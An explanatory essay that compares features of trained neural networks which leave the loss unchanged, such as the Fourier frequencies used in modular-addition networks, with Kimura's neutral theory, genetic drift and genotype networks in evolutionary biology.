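# Neutral theory and genetic drift as models for explaining features of trained neural networks that do not affect the loss

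## Features of a trained network that the loss does not explain

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the network do a task well, and it relies on a single measure of how badly the network is doing, called the loss. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) defines the loss as the discrepancy between the network's outputs and the correct answers in the data.

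The search goes in small steps. For each weight, the gradient of the loss gives a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. A training step moves every weight a short way against its slope, and the learning rate sets how short. Computing the gradient on all the data is slow, so most training runs compute it on a minibatch, a small random batch of examples, and draw a fresh batch for the next step. The minibatch gradient differs from the gradient on all the data, and that difference is the minibatch noise. Many runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, whatever the data. Write w for a weight, g for its slope on the current batch, η for the learning rate and λ for the strength of the weight decay. The simplest version of one step is then

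w → w − η(g + λw)

Training often selects a feature because it lowers the loss, since everything in this rule except the noise and the decay term pushes toward lower loss. But most networks have more weights than their task needs, and many weight settings, called the equal-loss set, reach the same loss. If every network in this set has a feature, the low loss explains it. If only some have it, the low loss explains why training ended somewhere in the set, but not why the trained network has the feature. A feature that could have been different without changing the loss is called a loss-neutral feature.

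### The same problem in biology

Biologists have argued over a similar problem for decades. Genes come in different versions, called variants, and a mutation is a copying error that produces a new one. An organism's fitness is its expected number of surviving offspring. Natural selection is the process by which variants that raise fitness tend to become more common over generations. In an adaptationist explanation, a feature exists because selection favoured it for some benefit. The equivalent explanation for a network is that a feature exists because it helps lower the loss.

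The classic criticism of explaining each trait by its benefit comes from Gould and Lewontin's *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). They wrote that their colleagues split organisms into traits, proposed a benefit for each, and looked for another benefit when a proposal failed, so that no evidence could count against the approach. One alternative they listed is that several solutions can be equally good. The West Indian land snail *Cerion* almost always has a white, thick, squat shell on rocky, windy coasts, and selection accounts for that. But the snails have two developmental routes to whiteness, two to thickness and three to squatness, and all twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas. Why different islands have different combinations is a question about history, and Gould and Lewontin doubted that anyone would learn much by asking which combination is best.

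The machine-learning researcher Naomi Saphra argues in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* that people who examine only the finished network, and ignore how it developed during training, have trouble telling a good analysis from a just-so story.

### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition is a concrete example of the problem, because researchers know in some detail how small networks do it. It is addition on a clock face, where the count returns to the start after the last number, so 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a clock with 113 numbers. They trained a very small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. They used strong weight decay and computed the gradient on the whole training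 set at each of 40,000 steps. The experiment therefore had no minibatch noise, which matters for explanations that rely on such noise.

Nanda and colleagues then took the trained network apart and found waves. The first part of the network, the embedding, turns each input number into a list of 128 numbers, and these lists arrange the inputs on circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/113. Frequency 1 gives the ordinary clock face, while at frequency 14 each step from one number to the next jumps 14 places round. Later layers combine the angles of a and b into the angle of a + b. For each candidate answer c the network then produces a score, which is close to a weighted sum, over its frequencies, of

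cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each of these waves peaks at the right answer, but a single wave can be almost as high at a wrong one. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still gets 0.998 of the maximum. At k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so adding the two waves separates it from the right one. The network used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. There are only 56 because k and 113 − k describe the same circle.

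The evidence for this account is good. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent. More recent work, such as *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), starts from the same description of the computation.

### Four kinds of loss-neutral feature

Some changes to the weights leave the network's output the same on every input. If two neurons in the same layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, the next layer adds up the same contributions in a different order. A layer of 512 neurons has 512! such orderings, a number with more than a thousand digits. Networks with ReLU neurons, which pass positive inputs on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, have another exact symmetry. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and its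 bias (a constant added to its input) by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α cancels the change. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) writes this operation as (w, b, a) → (αw, αb, a/α), where w is the incoming weights, b the bias, and a the outgoing weights. When α is greater than 1, applying the operation to every neuron in a layer scales up that layer's incoming weights and scales down the next layer's.

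These symmetries follow from the architecture alone. The weights have much more freedom to change if the outputs must stay the same only on a given set of data. Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026), in *Flat oceans*, measured this freedom in ReLU networks trained to read handwritten digits. In the second and third layers, a layer's weights could move some distance along between 16 and 64 per cent of their independent directions without changing the outputs on the data. Beyond the obvious cases, most of this freedom came from neurons that respond to only some of the images. Weights that matter only for the images a neuron does not respond to can change freely, as long as the neuron stays off for those images.

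A trained network can also have redundant parts, meaning more parts than the task requires. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a clock of 59 numbers and found that three to five frequencies survived training. When they cut a trained network down to one frequency, it could not do the task. With two, its loss was still considerable, and with three it was near zero. Networks with larger embeddings kept more frequencies, which Ding and colleagues describe as redundancy. Redundant frequencies can still be in use, however. Deleting any of the five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network hurts its performance, yet the same set-up with a different random start produced a network with only three frequencies and a slightly lower test loss.

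Some features are leftovers that do little or nothing in the finished network. The embedding of Nanda and colleagues' network contains a sixth frequency, which the later layers hardly use. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a network with six clear circles in its embedding. Three of them were enough for 99.7 per cent accuracy, while the other three reached only 16.7 per cent. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the weaker circles formed early in training to correct the errors of the stronger ones, and that weight decay later removed most of their influence. The weaker circles would then be vestigial, like the human tailbone, a comparison Saphra makes in *Interpretability Creationism*. A Quanta Magazine interview with Saphra (2025) raises the same possibility for structures in language models that look important, but only as a suggestion, without a measurement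 like Zhong and colleagues'.

Finally, networks can reach the same loss by different algorithms. In the best-known and most disputed example, Zhong and colleagues argued that some networks add angles, as described above (the "Clock"), while others average the two input points and find which slice of the disc the average falls in (the "Pizza"). The Pizza's scores have an extra factor that depends on the distance between a and b. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, replied that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded Zhong and colleagues' own networks and found that the first-layer activity of the supposed Clock formed the same disc as that of the Pizza. They concluded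 that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

A safer example is a single network at two times. Nanda and colleagues' network had memorised its training sums by about step 1,400. From then until about step 9,400, the loss on those sums stayed flat while the way the network computed them changed. At each stage, Nanda and colleagues deleted the five frequencies from the scores and measured the loss on the training sums again. The deletion raised the loss only a little early on, but a great deal later, so the network had come to depend on waves for sums it had previously answered from memory. The two methods differ enormously on sums outside the training set, but training computes its gradient from the training sums alone, and the methods were about equally good on those. Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, so training can favour one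 solution over another even when their losses are equal.

### Why these frequencies?

Nanda and colleagues repeated their main experiment with four other random seeds, which determine the random choices in a run, including the starting weights. All four networks used waves to add, but each had its own set of frequencies.

| Network | Frequencies | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
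| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ |

Three frequencies (31, 42 and 52) appear in two networks each, and none appears in three. Drawing sets of these sizes at random from the 56 frequencies would produce 2.8 such coincidences on average. The overlap is therefore no evidence of a bias toward particular frequencies, though five networks are too few to rule out a mild one.

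There is also a mathematical reason to expect the loss not to favour any particular frequency. Multiplying every number on the clock by the same nonzero number d leaves the task unchanged, because da + db = d(a + b), but it turns a wave of frequency k into one of frequency dk. Since 113 is prime, a suitable d turns any frequency into any other. McCracken and colleagues use this relabelling to convert neurons of different frequencies to frequency 1, after which neurons from quite different networks look alike.

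The argument is exact only for the full table of sums, and a random 30 per cent of the table upsets the balance a little. It is also weaker for combinations of frequencies, because the relabelling links a set of five to only 55 others out of roughly 3.8 million possible sets. Sets that it does not link may differ in how well their waves cancel at the near misses. Judging by the tabulated test losses, the differences among the sets that training reaches are small.

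Some networks learn every possible frequency. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained two-layer networks with 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, and all 11 possible frequencies appeared. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that in such networks each frequency takes up a nearly equal share of the neurons. Each neuron almost always ends up with one frequency, so the question in these networks is which frequency a given neuron learns. According to McCracken and colleagues, networks with a trainable embedding or more hidden layers keep far fewer frequencies, so the question for them is which frequencies the whole network keeps.

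Lowering the loss does not explain why the main network ended up with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, because 40, 44 and 53 also lower the loss. There are five possible explanations. The first is that chance alone determined which of the equally good options the network learned. The model for this is genetic drift, the random change in how common gene variants are when a finite population passes on only a sample of its genes, as in Kimura's neutral theory of molecular evolution. Second, a search that does not favor any good solution over another will usually first find the kind that the most weight settings produce. Third, a ratchet, meaning a process whose steps are easy to take and hard to reverse, could build up features that never brought any benefit. Fourth, minibatch noise could push the weights steadily toward one part of the equal-loss set. Fifth, the starting weights may have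 determined the outcome before training began, as He and colleagues argue for two-layer networks, where the frequencies in each neuron compete and the winner depends on their initial strength and alignment.

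## Kimura's neutral theory: chance decides among equals

Population genetics has an exact model of how chance can decide between equally good options. The geneticist Motoo Kimura built a theory of evolution on it in 1968, and Jack King and Thomas Jukes published much the same theory in *Non-Darwinian Evolution* (1969). Kimura's book *The Neutral Theory of Molecular Evolution* (1983) gives the full version. Kimura argued that most of the differences in DNA and proteins between species, and most of the variation within a species, consist of neutral variants, which make no difference to survival or reproduction. Genetic drift, the random change in how common a variant is from one generation to the next, made some of them common and eliminated others. Kimura accepted that natural selection produced eyes and wings, and that many mutations are harmful. But selection removes harmful mutations quickly,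 so they contribute little to the differences between species.

Kimura's original argument was based on the speed of evolution. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had estimated that selection needs about 300 generations to replace one variant with another in a mammal, because carriers of the old variant have to die or leave fewer offspring. Kimura compared the proteins of different mammals and calculated that a typical lineage had replaced about one DNA letter every two years. Selection could not have worked that fast if Haldane's estimate was right, so Kimura concluded that most of the replacements were neutral. Haldane's limit turned out to depend heavily on how selection acts, and the case for the theory now rests on other evidence, much of which starts from a simple model of random sampling.

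### A lottery among gene copies

The Wright–Fisher model, named after the geneticists Sewall Wright and Ronald Fisher, describes a population of N individuals. Each individual carries two copies of a gene, so the population has 2N copies. To make the next generation, the model draws 2N copies at random from the current one, putting each copy back after the draw. By chance, some copies leave several descendants and others leave none.

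Suppose a neutral variant makes up a fraction p of the copies. Its expected fraction in the next generation is also p, but the actual fraction scatters around that value with variance

p(1 − p)/2N

In a population of 1,000 where half the copies carry the variant, that fraction typically changes by about 1.1 percentage points in a generation. With 100 individuals the typical change is 3.5 points, and with a million it is 0.035 points.

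Without new mutations, these random steps eventually take the fraction to 0 or 1, where it stays. The variant has then either disappeared or reached fixation, meaning that every member of the population carries it. The expected fraction never changes, so it is still p at the end. Because the actual fraction is then either 0 or 1, its expected value equals the chance of fixation, which must therefore be p. A new mutation starts as one copy among 2N, so its chance of fixation is 1/(2N).

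When N = 1,000, a new neutral variant has a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching fixation. About 37 per cent of new neutral variants disappear in the first generation. The few that reach fixation take about 4N generations on average, or 4,000 here.

Kimura's best-known result concerns the substitution rate, the rate at which new variants reach fixation. Let μ be the chance that a gene copy mutates into a new neutral variant in one generation. The population then produces 2Nμ such variants per generation, and each has a 1/2N chance of fixation:

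2Nμ × 1/2N = μ

In a population of N = 1,000 with a mutation rate of μ = 0.00001, a new neutral variant appears about once every 50 generations. One in 2,000 of these variants reaches fixation, which makes one substitution every 100,000 generations. A population of a million produces 20 new variants per generation, but each has only a one in two million chance of fixation, so population size cancels out and the rate is still one substitution every 100,000 generations.

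In Kimura's theory, a sequence evolves at its neutral mutation rate, which gives a testable prediction. Where a protein's exact sequence matters, most mutations are harmful and few are neutral, so the sequence should change more slowly than where it hardly matters. The data supported this. Fibrinopeptides, fragments that the body cuts off and discards when blood clots, evolve extremely fast. The surface of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, evolves almost ten times as fast as the pockets that hold its iron. If evolution were mainly a process of improvement, one might instead expect the important parts to change most.

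The cancellation depends on mutations staying neutral. Draghi, Parsons and Plotkin (2011) point out that Kimura's result works well for mutations that are neutral in every environment and in combination with any other genes, and ask about mutations that are neutral only in the genetic background where they arose. Later mutations elsewhere can make these mutations helpful or harmful. Much of the freedom that Lanzillotta and Hofmann measured in trained networks is conditional in the same way, because a change to other weights can switch on a neuron that was off.

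### When a small advantage counts

Kimura also worked out the odds for variants that are not quite neutral. The selection coefficient s measures the advantage: an individual with one copy of the variant has a fitness of 1 + s, and one with two copies has 1 + 2s, where 1 is the fitness of everyone else. For small s, the chance that a single new copy reaches fixation is approximately

(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

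As s shrinks to zero, this chance approaches 1/2N. The table lists the chance divided by 1/2N, which shows how much better or worse a variant does than a neutral one in the same population.

| Selection coefficient s | N = 1,000 | N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | 40 | 3,960 |
| +0.001 | 4.1 | 400 |
| +0.0001 | 1.2 | 40 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.0001 | 0.81 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| −0.001 | 0.07 | practically 0 |

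In a population of 1,000, a variant with an advantage of 0.0001 reaches fixation only 1.2 times as often as a neutral one, while a variant with an advantage of 0.01 does so about 40 times as often. Even the second variant has only a 2 per cent chance of fixation, because most new variants die out by chance while they are still rare. Whether drift or selection dominates depends largely on Ns, the population size multiplied by the advantage. Genetic drift dominates when the magnitude of Ns is far below 1, and selection does when it is far above 1.

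The formula assumes an idealised population. Real populations rise and fall in size, and a few individuals may have most of the offspring, both of which strengthen genetic drift. Biologists therefore measure selection against the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealised population that would show as much genetic drift as the real one. Ne is often far smaller than the actual number of individuals.

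In 1973 Tomoko Ohta, a colleague of Kimura's, used this dependence on population size to explain an observation that didn't fit the neutral theory. Kimura's rate μ is per generation, so species with short generations should evolve faster per year. Their non-coding DNA does, but their proteins evolve at roughly the same yearly rate as those of long-lived species. Ohta's nearly neutral theory proposes that many changes to proteins are slightly harmful. Such changes can still reach fixation in small populations, which long-lived species tend to have, and this compensates for their longer generations. In the table, a variant with s = −0.0001 is nearly as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one among 1,000 individuals, but has no realistic chance among 100,000.

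How much neutral theory explains depends on the proportion of mutations that are only slightly harmful, which varies between animals. Lohmueller (2026), in *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals*, reports estimates for natural populations of 11 species and subspecies. In mammals, 22 to 47 per cent of mutations that change a protein were strongly harmful (a selection coefficient, s, of −0.01 or worse). The figure was at most 5.4 per cent in insects and birds, where more of the mutations were weakly harmful.

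Ohta's theory implies a drift barrier, a term from the geneticist Michael Lynch. Selection can refine a trait only until the benefit of the next improvement is too small to outweigh the effects of random sampling. Lecture slides from ICTS, a research centre in Bengaluru, put that limit at about 1/Ne. The trait therefore stays short of its optimum, and its exact state depends partly on chance.

By the same reasoning, chance could decide between two solutions with slightly different losses, as long as the difference is small compared with the randomness in training. To call the small differences in test loss among Nanda and colleagues' five networks effectively neutral, we would need a noise level to compare them with. Their main run had no minibatch noise, and so no obvious counterpart to 1/Ne.

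### A null hypothesis and its critics

Because neutral theory makes quantitative predictions, biologists use it as a null hypothesis, which they must reject before concluding that selection favoured a feature. Many of the tests rely on the redundancy of the genetic code. Some changes to a gene, called synonymous, leave its protein the same and are close to neutral, while nonsynonymous changes alter the protein. The ratio ω is the nonsynonymous substitution rate divided by the synonymous rate, with each rate corrected for how many changes of that kind are possible. A value near 1 is consistent with neutrality. A lower value indicates that selection removed harmful changes to the protein, and a higher value indicates that it promoted beneficial ones.

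John McDonald and Martin Kreitman refined this comparison in 1991 by adding the variation within species. In one fruit fly gene, they counted 7 nonsynonymous and 17 synonymous differences fixed between species, but 2 nonsynonymous and 42 synonymous variants within species. Neutral theory predicts the same ratio of nonsynonymous to synonymous changes in both groups. The excess of fixed nonsynonymous changes suggests positive selection, in which beneficial variants spread so quickly that they add little to the variation within a species. A comparable test for a neural network would need changes known to be neutral. Natural candidates are changes along exact symmetries of the weights, such as rescaling a ReLU neuron in a run without weight decay.

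Biologists have argued about how often the null hypothesis holds since Kimura proposed it. In the 1970s and 1980s, selectionists attributed most variation within species to balancing selection, which keeps several variants in circulation because each is sometimes an advantage. Neutralists held that the same variants were on their way to fixation or loss. One problem for the neutralists was that abundant species turned out to be only slightly more diverse than rare ones, whereas neutral variation should grow in proportion to effective population size.

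Biologists still disagree about the neutral theory, even with genome sequences to test it. Andrew Kern and Matthew Hahn argued in *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection* (2018) that adaptive change is so widespread, both within and between species, that biologists can firmly reject the theory as a general account. Jeffrey Jensen and colleagues replied in 2019 that Kimura's theory had always included the constant removal of harmful mutations, and that any claim of adaptation must be tested against a baseline that combines this removal with genetic drift and changes in population size. Chen (2021) surveyed primates, birds, fruit flies and the plant *Arabidopsis*, and reported that selection against harmful mutations rarely stays constant for long and that standard tests often mistake its changes for positive selection.

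The most direct challenge to neutral theory came in November 2025, when Song, Chen and colleagues reported in *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* that about 1 per cent of nonsynonymous mutations were beneficial in the data they analysed. The data came from existing deep mutational scans of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*, in which researchers make many versions of a gene and measure the fitness of the cells that carry each one. Earlier estimates of the share of beneficial mutations were indirect. As *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* recounts, researchers let mutations build up in flies, bacteria or yeast under relaxed selection and measured the decline in fitness, or they compared the genomes of different species. Both methods suggested that beneficial mutations are rare.

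Under Kimura's formula, beneficial mutations can account for most substitutions even if they make up only one per cent of all mutations. In a population with an effective size of 10 million, the figure Song and colleagues mainly assumed, a mutation with an advantage of just 0.001 is about 40,000 times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one. If one mutation in a hundred had that advantage and the rest were neutral, beneficial substitutions would outnumber neutral ones by about 400 to 1. Song and colleagues themselves estimate that beneficial mutations should account for about 99 per cent of nonsynonymous substitutions.

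The scans imply values of ω above 10,000, but comparisons between species give low values. Song and colleagues explain the gap by changes in the environment. A mutation that helps in one environment often harms in another, which biologists call antagonistic pleiotropy. Such a mutation starts to spread, but the environment changes before it reaches fixation, and selection then makes it rarer. Its effect must be harmful on average over many generations, because their simulations did not match the observed patterns when the average was close to zero or positive. Populations are therefore always adapting, but the mutations that reach fixation are mostly neutral.

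They tested part of this by growing yeast for 800 generations in constant and changing environments, with 12 replicate populations per treatment. They counted a mutation as beneficial if the same gene had mutated in at least two replicates, a rule that gave about 10 per cent false positives in their simulations. Changing environments led to a smaller share of beneficial substitutions and a lower ω, as the model predicts. *Deep mutational scans clarify the record of evolution* (2025), a commentary in *Nature Ecology & Evolution*, which also published the study, accepts that the simulations and the experiment reconcile the laboratory findings with the long-term record.

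The published reviews raise some good objections. One reviewer noted that the scans left out essential genes, in which many mutations are lethal, and that most of the measured benefits were tiny and close to the detection limit. Song and colleagues answered that fewer than 20 per cent of genes in either species are essential, and that the conclusion held under stricter cut-offs and even with a tenfold reduction in the share of beneficial mutations. The objection about laboratory conditions is harder to answer, since nobody knows how well these measurements represent life in the wild. Another reviewer, Olivier Tenaillon, pointed out that the model depends on how fast the environment changes. If it changes much more slowly, beneficial mutations reach fixation, and if it changes much faster, they barely spread before the next change. According to SciTechDaily, Zhang, the senior author, also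 cautions that the data come from single-celled organisms.

Of two results from late 2026, one supports selection and the other supports genetic drift. *Common, consequential, and actively maintained* (Petrov, 2026) reviews studies that follow selection while it happens and have found hundreds to thousands of places in the genome where common variants strongly affect fitness. Petrov concludes that balancing selection must be maintaining these variants. Feng (2026) reported in the newspaper *China Science Daily* on a marine bacterium whose 45 sequenced strains fall into 14 lineages. Different parts of the genome imply different family trees, as happens when a varied ancestral population splits quickly and each branch keeps a random share of the old variants. Simulations without selection also produced diverging lineages, which shows that drift is sufficient but not that selection was absent.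 The result is striking because bacterial populations are so large that biologists had expected drift to matter little in them.

The dispute is a reason for caution when inferring from trained networks how their features arose. Nanda and colleagues' five networks have five unrelated sets of frequencies, which look as if they were drawn at random with none favored. But Song and colleagues' model shows that a record can look neutral even though selection acted throughout. For example, a feature might help on some minibatches and hurt on others, with neither effect visible in the final loss. To show that chance determined the frequencies, researchers would have to examine the training process as well as the trained networks.

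### From a population to a single network

Training adjusts one network and has no population whose members reproduce or die, so it is not obvious what could correspond to the 2N random draws. A few mathematical results partly answer this question.

Guy Sella and Aaron Hirsh showed in 2005 that a whole population can behave like a single object. They assumed that mutations are so rare that each one reaches fixation or disappears before the next arrives. Nearly all the time, then, every member of the population has the same genotype (the same set of gene variants), and evolution consists of jumps from one genotype to another. Kimura's formula gives the rate of each jump. Take two genotypes, A and B, where B has an advantage s and mutation is equally likely in both directions. Dividing the chance of a jump from A to B by the chance of a jump from B to A gives

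e^((4N − 2)s)

Over a long time, the population spends that many times as long at B as at A. With N = 1,000 and s = 0.0001, the factor is 1.5, which matches the ratio of 1.21 to 0.81 in the table. With s = 0.01, it is more than 10¹⁷. If the two genotypes are equally fit, the factor is 1 and the population divides its time equally between them.

This pattern is known in physics as the Boltzmann distribution. A system at temperature T spends time in a state of energy E in proportion to e^(−E/T), so it stays near low energies when cold and ranges widely when hot. In Sella and Hirsh's result, the negative logarithm of fitness takes the place of energy and population size takes the place of 1/T, so a small population corresponds to a high temperature.

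The result is exact, but it describes long-run averages in a constant environment. In *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life*, Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022) accept the parallel between genetic drift and heat but object to equating population size with inverse temperature, because changing environments and stress that raises the mutation rate also add randomness, whatever the population size. They prefer to define temperature as a measure of all the randomness in evolution, with population size as one contributor. That broader definition would suit neural networks better, since their training has sources of randomness but no population size.

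*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) makes a more direct link to training. Neuroevolution trains a network by mutation and selection instead of by calculating slopes. The paper's version uses a single network. Each step adds to every weight a small random number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the loss U falls or stays the same, the procedure keeps the change. If the loss rises by ΔU, the procedure keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where β is again an inverse temperature.

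Whitelam and colleagues proved that when the mutations are very small, the weights x follow

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2)∇U + noise

where ∇U is the gradient of the loss, and the noise is equally strong in every direction, with variance σ² per unit of time. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2, plus random shaking. The reason is simple. A small mutation and its mirror image change the loss by equal and opposite amounts. The network always keeps the one that goes downhill and sometimes rejects the one that goes uphill, so the moves that it keeps point downhill on average.

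In directions that leave the loss unchanged, the gradient is zero and only noise moves the weights. After t steps, each weight has typically moved by σ√t from where it started. The network keeps every loss-neutral mutation whatever the value of β, just as Kimura's rate of neutral substitution equals the mutation rate μ whatever the population size N. The long-run distribution also matches Sella and Hirsh's, because the network visits weight settings in proportion to e^(−βU), so settings with equal loss are equally likely. However, a drifting weight never has to settle, unlike a neutral variant in a population, which eventually reaches fixation or disappears.

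Whitelam and colleagues checked the theory on networks that learned a sine wave. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 weights and biases, the average of 100 runs of mutation and selection was essentially identical to the network that gradient descent produced. In a test with a single hidden layer and β set to 1,000, individual runs hardly resembled gradient descent, though the average of 1,000 runs did. Loss-neutral features belong to single runs, so agreement on average does little to explain them. The average also matches gradient descent only while the runs stay close together, because the average slope over scattered networks is not the slope at the average network. Runs that settled on different frequencies would have been too far apart for the match to hold.

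The proof also assumes that the loss depends only on the weights, as it does when a run uses all the data at every step. All the randomness therefore comes from the mutations, so the proof doesn't show whether minibatch noise behaves the same way.

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, start from training with minibatch gradients, usually called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In their evolutionary algorithm, each generation is N randomly altered copies of a network, and the best copy becomes the parent of the next generation. They proved that as N grows to infinity, the step from parent to best copy converges on average to the SGD step for the same minibatch. With unlimited random copies inside a tiny sphere around the current weights, the best copy lies in the direction of steepest improvement.

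The theorem requires a smooth loss, a learning rate close to zero and a nonzero gradient. It therefore does not cover motion within the equal-loss set, where the gradient on all the data is zero. The algorithm's biological assumptions are also far from neutral. Kucharavy and colleagues adopt a model of evolution in which Ns is much larger than 1, so selection dominates, and Nμ is below 1, so mutations arrive one at a time. Kimura's theory, by contrast, concerns variants for which Ns is close to zero.

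Genetic drift enters Kucharavy and colleagues' argument only when the population is finite. The best of a few random tries approximates the gradient step poorly, and they treat the error as noise similar to minibatch noise. In 100 dimensions, the chance that a random direction falls within 30 degrees of the gradient is less than one in 10³⁰. Yet with only 20 copies per generation, their algorithm trained a digit-reading network of 9,854 weights to more than 60 per cent accuracy in 800 steps. They explain this by proposing that large networks have many useful directions. SGD steps from different minibatches of four images typically pointed about 80 degrees apart, so a random try does not have to match any particular one. This is a plausible interpretation of one experiment on a small network, but the theorem does not cover it.

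Kucharavy and colleagues also borrow the biological idea that a flat fitness peak tolerates genetic drift. They suggest that a network whose loss changes little when its weights change has redundant features, which can substitute for one another. In their tests, such networks performed better on corrupted images but no better on new kinds of digit. The result fits the idea that redundancy can exist without improving performance on the task, though these networks also differed from the others in batch size and other training settings.

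Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022) make the broadest claim in a companion paper, *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning*. They describe evolution itself as a learning process and set the loss equal to −T log φ, where φ is fitness and T is temperature. They sort the variables that learning can adjust into three classes. Core variables are already well trained, and even small changes to them do serious damage. Adaptable variables can still improve. Neutral variables can change without affecting the loss, and Vanchurin and colleagues hold that these change fastest because only random fluctuation governs them.

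This applies Kimura's picture to networks, with change fastest where constraint is weakest. But Vanchurin and colleagues do not prove it. They link loss to fitness by definition, and their claim about neutral variables depends on noise that their training rule does not guarantee. Under that rule, a weight that does not affect the loss on any example has zero slope on every batch, so it never moves. A weight can wander only if its slopes differ from batch to batch and cancel on average. Nanda and colleagues' main run did not use minibatches, so it had no such variation. If the frequencies in that run were due to chance, the randomness must have come from the starting weights or the choice of training sums.

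## Genotype networks: the commonest solution is found first

In Kimura's theory, every new neutral variant has the same chance of fixation. But some forms of a molecule or an organism can still be much more likely to become fixed than others, because mutation produces them far more often. If a million gene sequences produce one form and only ten produce another, a random search will almost certainly find the common form first. Several researchers have made the same argument about neural networks, with weight settings in place of gene sequences.

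### Many sequences, few shapes

The idea goes back to an objection to evolution by the plant physiologist Frank Salisbury, who argued in 1969 that there are far too many possible gene sequences for mutation to find a useful one. The biologist John Maynard Smith answered in *Natural Selection and the Concept of a Protein Space* (1970) with a word game in which the player changes one letter at a time and every step has to be a real word, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. Most four-letter strings are nonsense, but the player never has to search through them. Maynard Smith argued that for evolution to work, proteins must form a similar network, in which single mutations lead from one working protein to the next.

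RNA made it possible to study such networks in detail. An RNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of unit, written A, C, G and U, that folds because some units pair with others. The pattern of pairs largely determines the molecule's shape, and a computer can quickly predict the pattern from the sequence. In *From sequences to shapes and back* (1994), Peter Schuster and colleagues reported that there are far more sequences than shapes, and that most sequences fold into a few common shapes. Sequences with the same common shape form large networks that extend across the space of possible sequences. Biologists now use the term genotype network for any set of genotypes with the same function, linked by single mutations. A population can cross such a network one neutral mutation at a time without losing the function.

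Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The Arrival of the Frequent*, report that the 1.1 trillion possible RNA sequences of 20 letters fold into 11,219 shapes, an average of about 98 million sequences per shape. But the most common shape has roughly ten billion times as many sequences as the rarest.

Sequences with the same shape can form several separate networks. Turning a G–C pair into a C–G pair requires changing both letters, and after the first change the two letters no longer pair. A shape with six pairs therefore has 2⁶ = 64 groups of sequences, and single mutations that preserve the shape never lead from one group to another.

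The biologist Andreas Wagner extended this picture to proteins, metabolism and the circuits by which genes switch each other on and off. According to *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*, Wagner noted that such results could apply wherever evolution works on discrete sequences. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* reports such unequal numbers for simplified proteins and for a model of how protein complexes assemble, as well as for RNA.

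### The arrival of the frequent

Schaper and Louis worked out how long a population needs to find a new shape. Suppose N individuals each carry one sequence of L letters, and each letter mutates with probability μ per generation. The population then produces about NLμ mutations per generation. If a fraction φ of the mutations from the current shape lead to a particular new shape, that shape appears about NLμφ times per generation. The median wait for its first appearance, in generations, is

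0.69 / (NLμφ)

With N = 1,000, L = 12 and μ = 0.001, a shape with φ = 0.067 typically appears in the first generation, while one with φ = 0.0015 typically takes nearly 40 generations.

The formula works when the population covers many sequences. If mutations are so rare that all its members have the same sequence, the population keeps producing the same mutants until genetic drift carries a neutral mutation to fixation, which brings new mutants within reach. The wait is then longer, but still inversely proportional to φ. Drift therefore affects the speed of the search, but shapes with larger φ still tend to appear first.

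In simulations with 20-letter RNA, the population found the most common shapes after about a thousand generations. After two billion generations, it had not found 42 per cent of the shapes that were one mutation away from its genotype network. The fraction φ roughly follows the total number of sequences with the new shape, but some common shapes can't be reached from a given network, so the starting network also affects which shapes the population finds.

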